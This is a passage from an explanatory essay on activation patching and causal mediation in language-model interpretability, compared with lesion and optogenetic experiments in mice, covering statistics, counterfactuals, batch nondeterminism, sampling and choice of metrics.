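Asiaee measured this remaining uncertainty in GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Other researchers had already identified groups of attention heads that seemed to do this. Asiaee ran the model on altered prompts, restored those heads' activations from the normal prompts, and scored how much of the normal behaviour returned, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average score for a group of 13 heads was 0.972.

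The uncertainty in that average depends on how much recovery varies across prompts. With 2,000 samples, a cautious statistical method that ignores the observed spread gave a margin of about 0.070 either way. A method that uses the spread gave about 0.005, because recovery varied little from one sample to the next. To establish that the 13 heads restored at least 0.90 of the behaviour, the first method needed 1,875 samples and the second needed 102. Both methods remain valid if researchers check the results as they come in and stop early, as they often do. Asiaee notes that narrow intervals don't show that the researcher chose a quantity that captures the mechanism.

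Pairing also helps researchers compare two explanations of the same network, because they can test both on the same inputs and interventions. Asiaee did this with two ways of shrinking one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256. The two versions differed by an estimated 3.3 percentage points in how often they disagreed with the original network. The margin of error was 6.7 points by a cautious method and 1.6 by a less cautious one, so only the less cautious method supported a real difference.

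### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers often want to know how much of an effect passes through one component. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, illustrated this with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, which is called the mediator.

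Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this idea to language models. The change of treatment becomes a change to the prompt, and the mediator becomes a neuron or an attention head. Write $x=0$ for the original prompt and $x=1$ for the changed one. Let $M(x)$ be the activation that the component computes on prompt $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ the output when the model reads prompt $x$ but the researcher sets the component to $m$. Then

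$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)),$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0)),$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)).$$

To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the prompt but holds the component at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the original prompt and gives the component the value it would have had on the changed prompt. This second procedure is activation patching, with the changed prompt as the source run and the original prompt as the destination run.

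One of Vig and colleagues' prompts was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They divided each difference by the original value, since ratios vary widely between prompts, so the total effect was

$$\frac{13.1-0.14}{0.14} \approx 92.6.$$

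This is a unit-level effect, and other prompts gave very different effects. In GPT-2 Small, the average total effect was about 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. Vig and colleagues suggest that the female professions may be more strongly stereotyped.

As an invented example of how the total effect divides, suppose that patching a group of neurons' "man" activations into the nurse prompt raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.42. The indirect effect is then (0.42 − 0.14)/0.14 = 2. If the ratio is 10.5 when the model reads "The man said that" with the same neurons held at their "nurse" values, the direct effect is (10.5 − 0.14)/0.14 = 74.

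Measuring the indirect effect would require a patient who doesn't take the drug but takes exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, and no patient can be in that state. A doctor could give every untreated patient two aspirins, but some would have taken none with the drug and others six. To give each patient the right amount, the doctor would need to know how many aspirins that patient would have taken on the drug, which can't be observed while the patient is off it. The indirect effect is a nested counterfactual, because one unobserved outcome depends on another.

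A crossover trial is the nearest practical substitute. The doctor gives the drug in one week and records how much aspirin the patient takes, then withholds the drug in another week and gives the same amount of aspirin. This works only if the patient's headaches would have been the same in both weeks (Holland's temporal stability) and the drug leaves no lasting effect (his causal transience). In a network, the source run supplies $M(1)$ exactly, and nothing carries over to the destination run except what the researcher writes in. Interpretability researchers now routinely measure the nested quantity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark in which every evaluation sets components to the values they would take on another input.

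The direct and indirect effects do not have to add up to the total effect. In the invented example they add up to 76, while the total is 92.6. The neurons raise the ratio by only 0.28 when the prompt contains "nurse", but by 2.6 when it contains "man", from 10.5 to 13.1. This dependence on the prompt is called an interaction, and the effects add up to the total only if the neurons contribute equally in both settings. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by defining the direct effect with the mediator at its changed value, $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(1))$. In the example this is about 90.6, and adding the indirect effect of 2 gives the total of 92.6. Two papers can therefore report different direct effects for the same component and both be correct.

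Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because these models are far from linear. They tested this with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the model has to resolve which person "she" refers to. The heads also acted fairly independently. The sum of their separate indirect effects differed from the effect of patching all of them together by at most 11.3%.

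Neurons behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, their separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, but patching all of them together at the profession word gave an effect of 112.3. The second figure must equal the total effect, because replacing every activation at the word amounts to replacing the word. A researcher who patched one neuron at a time, however exactly, would therefore have accounted for less than a twentieth of the total effect.

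Fotouhi and colleagues object that activation patching does not account for confounding by conversation topic. Political conversations, for example, may contain more toxic language, so a neuron that responds to politics could look like a neuron for toxicity. They recorded activations while two language models answered prompts, then reweighted the data to balance the topics. After this adjustment, more of the MLPs appeared to contribute to toxic answers.

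Confounding by topic is a good reason to distrust recorded activations, but topic can't confound a single patched run in the usual sense, because the patched run and its control use the same destination prompt. Topic can still mislead if the source prompt is toxic and political while the destination prompt is neither, because the patched activations then carry both differences and either may change the output. The calculated effect is still correct, but it is the combined effect of toxicity and topic.

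### Whether a rerun answers a counterfactual question

Vig and colleagues say their approach does not suffer from the fundamental problem of causal inference, because they can produce the model's output "under any conceivable interventions". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) appear to conclude the opposite in *Position*, arguing that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

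Joshi and colleagues base their argument on Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions by the evidence they need. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a certain activation tends to accompany refusals. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing that activation makes the model refuse more often. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular harmful request it complied with if the activation had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the middle rung, where it supports claims about average changes over a set of prompts.

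Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the output would have been if layer 5 had held the activation from "The Colosseum is in".

1. Work out from what happened everything else that determined the outcome.
2. Change the activation in layer 5.
3. Calculate the new outcome, keeping everything from step 1 fixed.

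They say that patching performs only the second step, and that the other two need a structural model, which describes how all the variables determine one another.

The first step is hard for a patient. To say how long Joyce would have lived with the new surgery, a doctor would have to infer her general health and many other things from how she did without it. For a single forward pass, the researcher has nothing to infer, because the prompt and the weights determine the whole computation. The third step is to run the remaining layers. Asiaee treats the network's own computation as the structural model, with the prompt as its only outside input. On this view, if the patched run outputs "Rome", then the model would have output "Rome" on that occasion with that activation. Joshi and colleagues don't rule this out, and they list when patching coincides with a counterfactual as a question for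 future research.

Their caution is more convincing when the question is about a concept. Suppose a model has complied with a harmful request, and a researcher asks whether it would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. No single activation corresponds to "recognising harm". The researcher could copy in activations from a more plainly worded version of the request, or add a pattern that tends to accompany refusals, in either layer 10 or layer 20. Rerunning the model gives an exact result for each choice, but one may produce a refusal where another doesn't, and the reruns can't show which choice matches the question.

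The researcher also has to decide what stays fixed. After a patch in layer 5, the later layers are normally recomputed using the new value. But the researcher could hold some of them at their original activations to isolate one route to the output. This tests a different counterfactual and may give a different result.

So the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Vig and colleagues are right that a network has no missing outcome once the researcher specifies which activations change, to what values, and what stays fixed. But "any conceivable" intervention is too broad, because people can conceive of changing a model's beliefs or intentions without knowing which activations that would change. Joshi and colleagues are right about such cases, but their general statement is too strong for a fully specified patch.

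Many papers move from one kind of claim to the other. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. A common example was a patching result described with a word such as "encodes", or with "the circuit", which implies there is only one circuit. Language models did most of the classification under human supervision, so the proportion is approximate.

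### Rounding errors and batches

On real hardware, rounding can cause small differences between the untouched and patched runs, in addition to those caused by the patch. Computers store most of a network's numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

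Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) finishes its thousands of parallel calculations is mostly not the cause of the resulting variation. Many engineers had blamed this order, which may be unpredictable. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit. The typical forward pass of a language model contains no operations whose order depends on which calculation finishes first.

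The order of additions depends on the batch, the set of prompts that the GPU processes together. To keep all its parts busy, the GPU may split a long sum into pieces when there are few prompts and leave it whole when there are many. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from attention code, where the batch size determines the number of pieces. A commercial chatbot processes each user's question in a batch with other people's, so the same question can get a slightly different calculation each time. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this dependence on the batch was the largest source of variation in SGLang, a program for running language models, even when the model always chose the most probable next word.

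Interpretability researchers can introduce the same problem by accident if they run the untouched prompt alone and then 64 patched versions together, because this changes the batch size as well as the activations. The rounding error would usually be tiny beside an effect of 8 points, but it could change the ranking of components whose effects are close to zero, or change which of two almost equally probable words ranks first. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test in which researchers sent OpenAI's models thousands of requests with fixed random seeds. The outputs diverged rarely, and mostly at a small number of positions in the text.

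Reruns can differ more seriously in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some of their weights. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of weights for one prompt can depend on the other prompts in the batch, because each group of weights has a limited capacity. Two runs might then use different parts of the network, as well as differing in rounding.

The easiest remedy is to use the same hardware, software, batch size and other prompts in the batch for both runs. This is usually possible because patching requires access to a model's internals, so researchers tend to run the model themselves. They can also run the untouched prompt at both batch sizes and measure how much the output changes. A patching effect no larger than that change could be a rounding error.

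If the batches have to vary, batch-invariant kernels still make an exact rerun possible. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a network's operations on a GPU, and batch-invariant ones add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations that need them, and LMSYS describes using them in SGLang. According to *DiFR*, results are then identical as long as the model, software and type of hardware stay the same.

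These kernels are slower. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a system handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens (words or word fragments) per second. When one of the 11 needed an exactly repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell by 56% to about 415 tokens per second. That slowdown is a serious problem for a company with millions of users, but a much smaller one for a researcher patching a few thousand prompts.

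### Text that the model writes

Exact reruns are harder when the outcome is a whole passage of text. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate program, the sampler, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. Two runs of an untouched model can therefore produce different answers, and after the first token that differs, the model is processing different text in each run.

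Suppose a patched model writes "Rome" where the unpatched model wrote "Paris". Fifty tokens later, one text is about the Tiber and the other is about the Seine. Some of that difference may come directly from the patch, but much of it arises because the later tokens depend on the earlier word. Similarly, a mouse's wrong choice on a trial with neural silencing can affect its behavior on the next trial.

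Researchers can avoid sampling by giving both runs the same words and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The comparison is then exact for each prompt. Vig and colleagues did this with "he" and "she", and with longer continuations such as "was caring", for which they combined the probabilities of the separate tokens. Because the researchers supply the words, this method doesn't measure what the model would write, which can matter for behaviour that develops over several sentences, such as refusing a request.

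Another remedy is to let the model write, but give the sampler the same random numbers in both runs. The usual method is the Gumbel-max trick. For every token $v$, the sampler takes the model's score $\ell_v$, adds a random number $g_v$ from a particular distribution, and picks the token with the highest sum:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + g_v).$$

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system for generating altered versions of students' writing. The researchers record the random numbers from one run, change the prompt, and replay the same numbers in a second run. Over many draws, the sampling method picks each token as often as its probability requires.

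Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Rome" with a score of 2.0 and "Paris" with a score of 1.0. Sampling adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the higher total. If the random numbers are 0.3 for "Rome" and 1.0 for "Paris", "Rome" wins by 2.3 to 2.0. A patch then changes the scores to 1.5 and 1.4. With the same random numbers, "Paris" wins by 2.4 to 1.8, so the patch must have caused the switch. With fresh random numbers, a switch would be only weak evidence that the patch had an effect, because even two unpatched runs would disagree about 39% of the time.

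*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies this method to models that researchers have altered internally. It draws the same distinction as Joshi and colleagues between interventions and counterfactuals. A sentence that the altered model generates with fresh random numbers shows what that model tends to produce. To learn how a particular sentence would have turned out, the researcher also needs the random numbers used to generate the original. If nobody recorded them, the researcher has to infer a plausible set from the text, which is the first step of Pearl's recipe.

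The answer then also depends on how the sampler works. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a model's probabilities alone don't determine the counterfactual text. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. One simple sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, then adds up the probabilities in order until the total reaches that number, so a draw of 0.35 gives B. If a patch changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.60 and 0.04, the same draw gives A, even though B has gained more than A. If the Gumbel-max trick had picked B before the patch, it would still pick B with the same random numbers, because B's probability has grown by the largest factor.

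The tendency to keep the original token unless there is a reason to switch comes from the sampler and is not a finding about the network, though it seems sensible. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always makes the observed token more probable in the counterfactual. A researcher who replays recorded random numbers through the sampler the model used can at least say what that system would have written, while inferring the numbers from finished text requires an assumption about the sampler.

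Sharing random numbers also helps in comparing models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shares them between a small and a large version of Llama, so that neither model benefits from a luckier draw. Sharing becomes less useful over a long text, because if the patched model inserts one extra word, the random number that originally helped choose the tenth token now applies at a different point in the sentence.

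For long answers, the most dependable method is to sample many times in each condition and compare the averages, but this brings back trial noise. Suppose a model refuses one prompt in 30 of 100 untouched runs and 50 of 100 patched runs. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. Networks still have an advantage because every run starts from the same state, so no answer depends on the ones before it. The researcher can keep reducing the error by adding runs, as far as the available computing power allows.

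## Deciding what to change and what to measure

With an exact rerun, a researcher can be sure that the intervention caused the difference in output. The meaning of that difference still depends on which value the researcher substitutes for the original activation and how they score the output. Neuroscientists face the same choices but have much less control over the replacement.

### Removing, forcing or substituting activity

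As before, let $M(x)$ be the activation that a component computes on prompt $x$. The researcher replaces it with some other value, which can come from several places:

| Change | In a brain | In a network | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Lesion, drug, silencing with light | Ablation | Zero, an average or another uninformative value |
| Forced activity | Electrical or optogenetic stimulation | Steering | $M(x) + v$ |
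| Substitution | Replaying a recorded pattern, approximately | Activation patching | $M(x')$, from another prompt $x'$ |

Steering means adding a chosen pattern $v$, such as one that tends to accompany refusals, to an activation. Like stimulating the cortex with an electrode, it shows what extra activity can make the system do, though the system may never produce that activity by itself.

As the Colosseum example showed, patching tests a narrower question than ablation. The reason is that whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation in the Colosseum run is the sum of a part for English, $e$, a part for statements about location, $s$, and a part for the landmark, $c$. In the Louvre run the first two parts are the same and the landmark part is $l$. Zero ablation removes $e + s + c$, so a change in the output could be due to any of them.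 Patching changes the activation by

$$(e+s+l)-(e+s+c) = l-c,$$

which concerns only the landmark. Real activations are not such tidy sums, but the reasoning carries over. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish the two politicians. It misses any component that merely establishes that the answer should be a country, even if the model could not answer without it.

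Another disadvantage of ablation is that the replacement value can itself do damage. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion from spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. Spoofing happens when later layers process the replacement as information about a different input, or when the replacement doesn't fit with the rest of what they receive.

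Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage is spoofing by searching for the constant value that least disturbed the model's predictions. Neither this constant nor a zero contains information about the particular input, so any extra damage from the zero must be spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small on the same two-name task as Asiaee. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as a zero, and 33.0% as much as the component's average activation. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore spoofing.

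Replacing a component's output with the best constant may instead understate the component's importance. If "Rome" were the right answer to every test prompt, the constant could supply "Rome", and a component that normally looked up the city would seem useless. Varying the answers, as Li and Janson's task does, reduces this risk.

Patching also makes the later layers process one input as if it were another, but the researcher does this deliberately and knows which other input it is. Silencing a brain area is closer to zero ablation, because neurons elsewhere suddenly stop receiving signals that normally reach them even at rest. The experimenter has no practical way to find the least disruptive substitute for those signals.

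### How the altered prompt sets the question

A single sentence can support many different patching experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda use "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Depending on which names the researcher swaps, patching traces different properties:

| Names in the altered prompt | Right answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
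| John and Alice … John | Alice | The name itself |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The name and its place in the opening pair |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The name but not its place, since the answer still comes second |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | Everything that depends on the names |

Comparing rows can narrow the question further. If a component has an effect with "John and Mary … Mary" but none with "Mary and John … Mary", it probably deals with the name's position rather than the person's identity.

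The choice of what to change can determine whether a search finds the most important components. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 Small, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching missed most of these heads. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method found all three. Neither result was wrong, but a researcher who tried only the first swap might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant.

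For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ in one small respect. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, patching all the components outside it, and checking that the behaviour persists.

### How large a part to change

Researchers also have to decide how much to change at once. Mehrdad Jazayeri, a neuroscientist at MIT, compares the brain to a mechanical clock in the Simons Foundation's *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain* (2017). Removing a cogwheel helps explain how the clock works, but removing a few atoms from a cogwheel does not. If an experimenter correctly predicts how a change will affect behaviour, the experimenter has probably changed a cogwheel. If knocking out a gene makes an animal behave strangely in a way nobody expected, the experimenter may be working on too small a scale. Jazayeri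 expects the right scale to depend on the task, with a few cells or genes for some instincts and large circuits for memory.

A researcher can patch a network at every scale using the same prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with whole layers and then moving to individual heads and neurons. The next step is path patching, which sends the new value to only one chosen later component while all the others receive the original.

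The effect of changing several components together need not equal the sum of their separate effects, as Vig and colleagues found with neurons. Zhang and Nanda found the same with MLPs when a larger model, GPT-2 XL, recalled facts. Restoring five neighbouring MLPs together had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or restoring them all may stop altered information from re-entering between them. Under either explanation, the peak is an effect of the whole group, not of its middle layer alone.

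### Writing recorded activity back into the cortex

The nearest biological equivalent of patching is to record which neurons respond to a stimulus, then make those neurons fire when the stimulus is absent. An electrode is too imprecise for this because its current excites whatever cells are nearby. In holographic optogenetics, a device shapes laser light into many small spots, each aimed at a chosen neuron. The experimenter can usually record from the surrounding neurons at the same time.

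Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained mice to lick for water when they saw stripes drifting in one direction (the "go" stimulus) and not to lick when they saw stripes at right angles to those. They identified a group of about 14 neurons in the primary visual cortex that tended to fire together in response to the go stimulus. They then excited two of these neurons, chosen because a statistical model suggested they could activate the rest.

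When the stripes on the screen were faint, exciting these neurons raised the average score of six mice from 58.3% to 82.6%. The score is the rate of correct licks minus the rate of mistaken ones. Exciting other neurons in the group did not activate more of its members, so the choice of neurons mattered.

Without any stripes, the same two neurons set off the whole group much less often, in only about 5% of attempts. The mice scored 70.8% when the light set off the whole group and 18.3% when it set off only part of it. This comparison is weaker evidence that the group drives licking than it appears, because the experimenters delivered the same light on both kinds of trial and did not choose which attempts would succeed. If being alert made a mouse more likely both to activate the whole group and to lick, the scores would differ even if the group had no influence on licking.

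Marshel, Kim and colleagues, in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), directly excited more of the relevant neurons. They picked about 40 neurons that preferred vertical or horizontal stripes, and random groups of matching size as controls. On some trials they showed stripes, and on others, mixed in at random, they excited one of the groups with no stripes on the screen. They rewarded or punished the mouse as if it had seen the corresponding stimulus.

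Only one of the seven mice could tell the vertical group from the horizontal group in its first session. The other six learned to do so after sessions that paired the light with faint stripes. In 112 later sessions, five mice were right on 89.5% of light-only trials and 91.1% of trials with real stripes. Performance levelled off once the light excited about 20 neurons.

The mice may have learned during training to treat the light-driven activity as an arbitrary signal, without experiencing it as stripes. To test this, Marshel and colleagues chose new groups of neurons with the same preferences. Three mice could distinguish the new groups without repeating the gradual training. Mice did not transfer what they had learned from one set of random groups to another, which suggests that the neurons' normal role in vision matters. Neurons that the light had not targeted also behaved much as they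 did when the mouse saw the matching stripes. The mice had to make only one distinction, so it is still unclear how closely the experience resembled seeing.

A more recent experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the pattern gets through. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) trained a computer program to tell from a mouse's neural activity which of four orientations the mouse was seeing. They then excited groups of neurons that shared a preferred orientation, with no picture present, and ran the same program on the resulting activity. The program's output matched the group's preferred orientation 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With activity only from visual areas further along the pathway, the figure was 27.1%.

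These figures are not directly comparable with those of Marshel and colleagues, whose mice had trained extensively on two orientations. The equivalent test in a network would be trivial, because patching the complete state between two layers makes every later layer compute exactly what it computed in the source run. A program reading those layers would therefore perform as well as it would on the source input.

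The gap arises mainly because light adds activity to a few dozen neurons and leaves the rest of the cortex in its current state. The light-sensitive proteins in these experiments excite neurons, so they cannot silence a neuron that real stripes would have quietened. The experimenters also selected neurons by their average preferences and drove them as a group, whereas patching copies the exact values from one run. The surrounding tissue then reacts to the stimulation. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) reports that exciting a small group of cells in the mouse visual cortex led to prolonged suppression of the neurons around them.

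The effect of stimulation also depends on the mouse's state. According to *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024), light stimulation helped mice detect faint stimuli and hindered their detection of strong ones, but only while they were engaged in the task.

### Noising and denoising

Most patching experiments use a normal prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and an altered version that does not. Noising copies an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies an activation from the normal prompt into the altered run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small invented circuit to show that noising and denoising can find different components.

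Components A and B both feed into C, and only C affects the output. Here 1 stands for a component's value on the normal prompt and 0 for its value on the altered one. In the first case, C is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so C = A AND B.

- **Noising** starts with A = B = 1. Changing A to 0 makes C = 0 and the behaviour breaks. Changing B does the same, and so does changing C directly, so noising finds all three components.
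- **Denoising** starts with A = B = 0. Changing A to 1 achieves nothing because B is still 0, and changing B alone fails for the same reason. Only patching C itself restores the behaviour.

If either input is enough, so that C = A OR B, the results are reversed. Noising A has no effect because B is still 1. Denoising A alone restores the behaviour.

| Circuit | Found by noising one component at a time | Found by denoising one component at a time |
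|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B, C | C |
| C = A OR B | C | A, B, C |

Both structures occur in real models. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND, and a head with a backup behaves like an OR.

Using both directions is safer than using one, but it can still miss components. In a circuit where C = (A AND B) OR D, noising A, B or D alone changes nothing, because the other route still works. Denoising D restores the behaviour, but denoising A or B alone does not. A researcher who patched one component at a time in both directions would therefore find C and D but miss A and B. Patching A and B together in the altered run would reveal them, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra component.

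Denoising can also mislead by restoring an answer without patching every essential component. In Heimersheim and Nanda's second invented circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Denoising this neuron alone restores the answer completely, even though the head and both input words are also essential, because the patched value comes from a run in which they worked normally and already includes their contributions. Successful denoising therefore shows that the patched components form a complete cross-section of the circuit, through which all the relevant information passes, but not that they are the whole circuit.

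Lesions and silencing resemble noising because they disrupt one part of a working system. Giving a knockout mouse a working copy of its missing gene resembles denoising. If a mouse lacked two genes that were both required for a behaviour, restoring either one alone would not bring the behaviour back, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither gene mattered.

### The phrase "necessary and sufficient"

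Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of which are sufficient to restore it. The words "maintain" and "restore" limit the claim to a particular pair of runs. "Necessary" and "sufficient" have stronger meanings in logic, where A is sufficient for B if B occurs whenever A does, and necessary if B never occurs without A. A lit match is sufficient to start a fire in a dry barn full of hay but not under water, so it is not sufficient in the logical sense. It is not necessary either, because lightning could also start the fire.

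Biologists often call some neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour when silencing them abolishes it and exciting them produces it. The phrase is controversial because such experiments rarely support the logical claim. Exciting the neurons works in an animal whose muscles, spinal cord and other brain areas are intact, and usually only after training. Silencing them shows that the behaviour failed under the conditions tested, but the animal might manage another way under different conditions.

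Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that activating their groups of neurons "can be necessary and sufficient" for a visually guided behaviour. The evidence for sufficiency is partial, because stimulating two neurons seldom activated the whole group without a visual stimulus. To test necessity, they excited unrelated neurons while the mouse watched the go stimulus, rather than silencing the group, and performance fell. Some of these unrelated neurons normally respond to the other stripes, so the misleading activity added by the light may have made the mice do worse. In Li and Janson's terms, the experiment could not separate deletion from spoofing. The results do support the more modest claim that changing activity in this part of the cortex can improve or impair performance of the task.

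Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021), in *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, point out a related error, known as the fallacy of the converse. If a circuit controls aggression, manipulating it should alter aggressive behaviour. But if manipulating a circuit alters aggressive behaviour, that doesn't prove the circuit controls aggression, since many other changes could have the same result. Similarly, patching a component can disturb a model's answer even if that component doesn't compute the answer.

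### Replacing words or adding noise

Before researchers settled on swapping words, many made the altered prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method in an influential 2022 study to argue that GPT-style models recall facts mainly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, while processing the last part of the subject's name.

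Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, they too found a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak almost disappeared. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

They suspect that noise disrupts more than the fact in question, because it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. In the task with two names, restoring one group of heads fully recovered the score for the right name after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng's group used, the model can still give the right answer, so there is nothing to restore.

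Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the earlier results as illusions, and on some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with word swaps than with noise. They recommend swaps where possible, as did Heimersheim and Nanda the following year. Li and Janson's later results give some support to realistic replacements. Their best constants ranked components in nearly the same order as patching from prompts with different names (a rank correlation of 0.907), while zero ablation agreed much less (0.590).

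### Choosing a score for the output

A patching result can also change when the researcher scores the same runs differently. The two commonest scores are the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is how far the right answer's score is ahead of a wrong one's. If only two answers are possible, a lead of $d$ gives the right answer a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

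Suppose a component adds 2 points to the lead. If the lead was −1, the probability rises from 27% to 73%, but if the lead was already 4, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The component adds the same amount to the lead in both cases, yet it would seem crucial in the first and negligible in the second to anyone measuring probability.

In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall, the choice of score affected which part of the subject seemed to matter more. They compared patching at the last word fragment of the subject with patching in the middle of it. With swapped words, the last fragment had 4.33 times as much effect when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as much when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle appeared to matter more when they measured logit difference.

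Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two such heads in the task with two names. After a word swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the ordinary variation between heads. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor. Lesion experiments have the same problem when a mouse is already guessing, because no lesion can make its score much worse.

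Counting right answers is even cruder. If ten components each add a little to the lead, only the one that happens to push the right answer into first place appears to have an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda accept this count for checking a finished circuit but prefer the logit difference when searching for one.

The logit difference has a weakness of its own, because a patch that simply breaks the model can look like a partial success. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 6 points on the Colosseum prompt and trails by 6 on the Louvre prompt. A researcher denoises the Louvre run and expresses the result as a fraction of the full difference:

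$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{normal}} - d_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If the patch scrambles the model so that both cities get the same score, the patched lead is 0 and the fraction is (0 + 6)/(6 + 6) = 0.5. The component then appears to have restored half of the model's knowledge that the Colosseum is in Rome, even though the model no longer favours either city. The researcher can detect this by checking the two scores separately, because the score for "Paris" will have fallen while the score for "Rome" will not have risen. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several scores for every experiment, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

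### When mossy cells seemed to calm aggressive mice

A member of Lewis and colleagues' team made a similar mistake in an experiment on mossy cells, a type of neuron in the hippocampus, in mice. Mice that live alone become aggressive, and a standard test is to put an unfamiliar mouse into the resident's cage and record the resident's attacks. The experimenters gave mossy cells an artificial receptor so that an injected drug would activate them, and compared these mice with others whose mossy cells made only a harmless fluorescent protein. The mice with activated mossy cells were less aggressive. The obvious conclusion was that these cells inhibit aggression.

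The experimenters then examined the brains for cFos, a protein that neurons make after intense activity. They expected to find it in the mossy cells, but they also found it in other kinds of neuron throughout the hippocampus, in a pattern typical of rodents that have had seizures. They rewatched the videos and saw that some of the mice had mild seizures during the encounters. The mice had probably attacked less because the seizures interrupted them.

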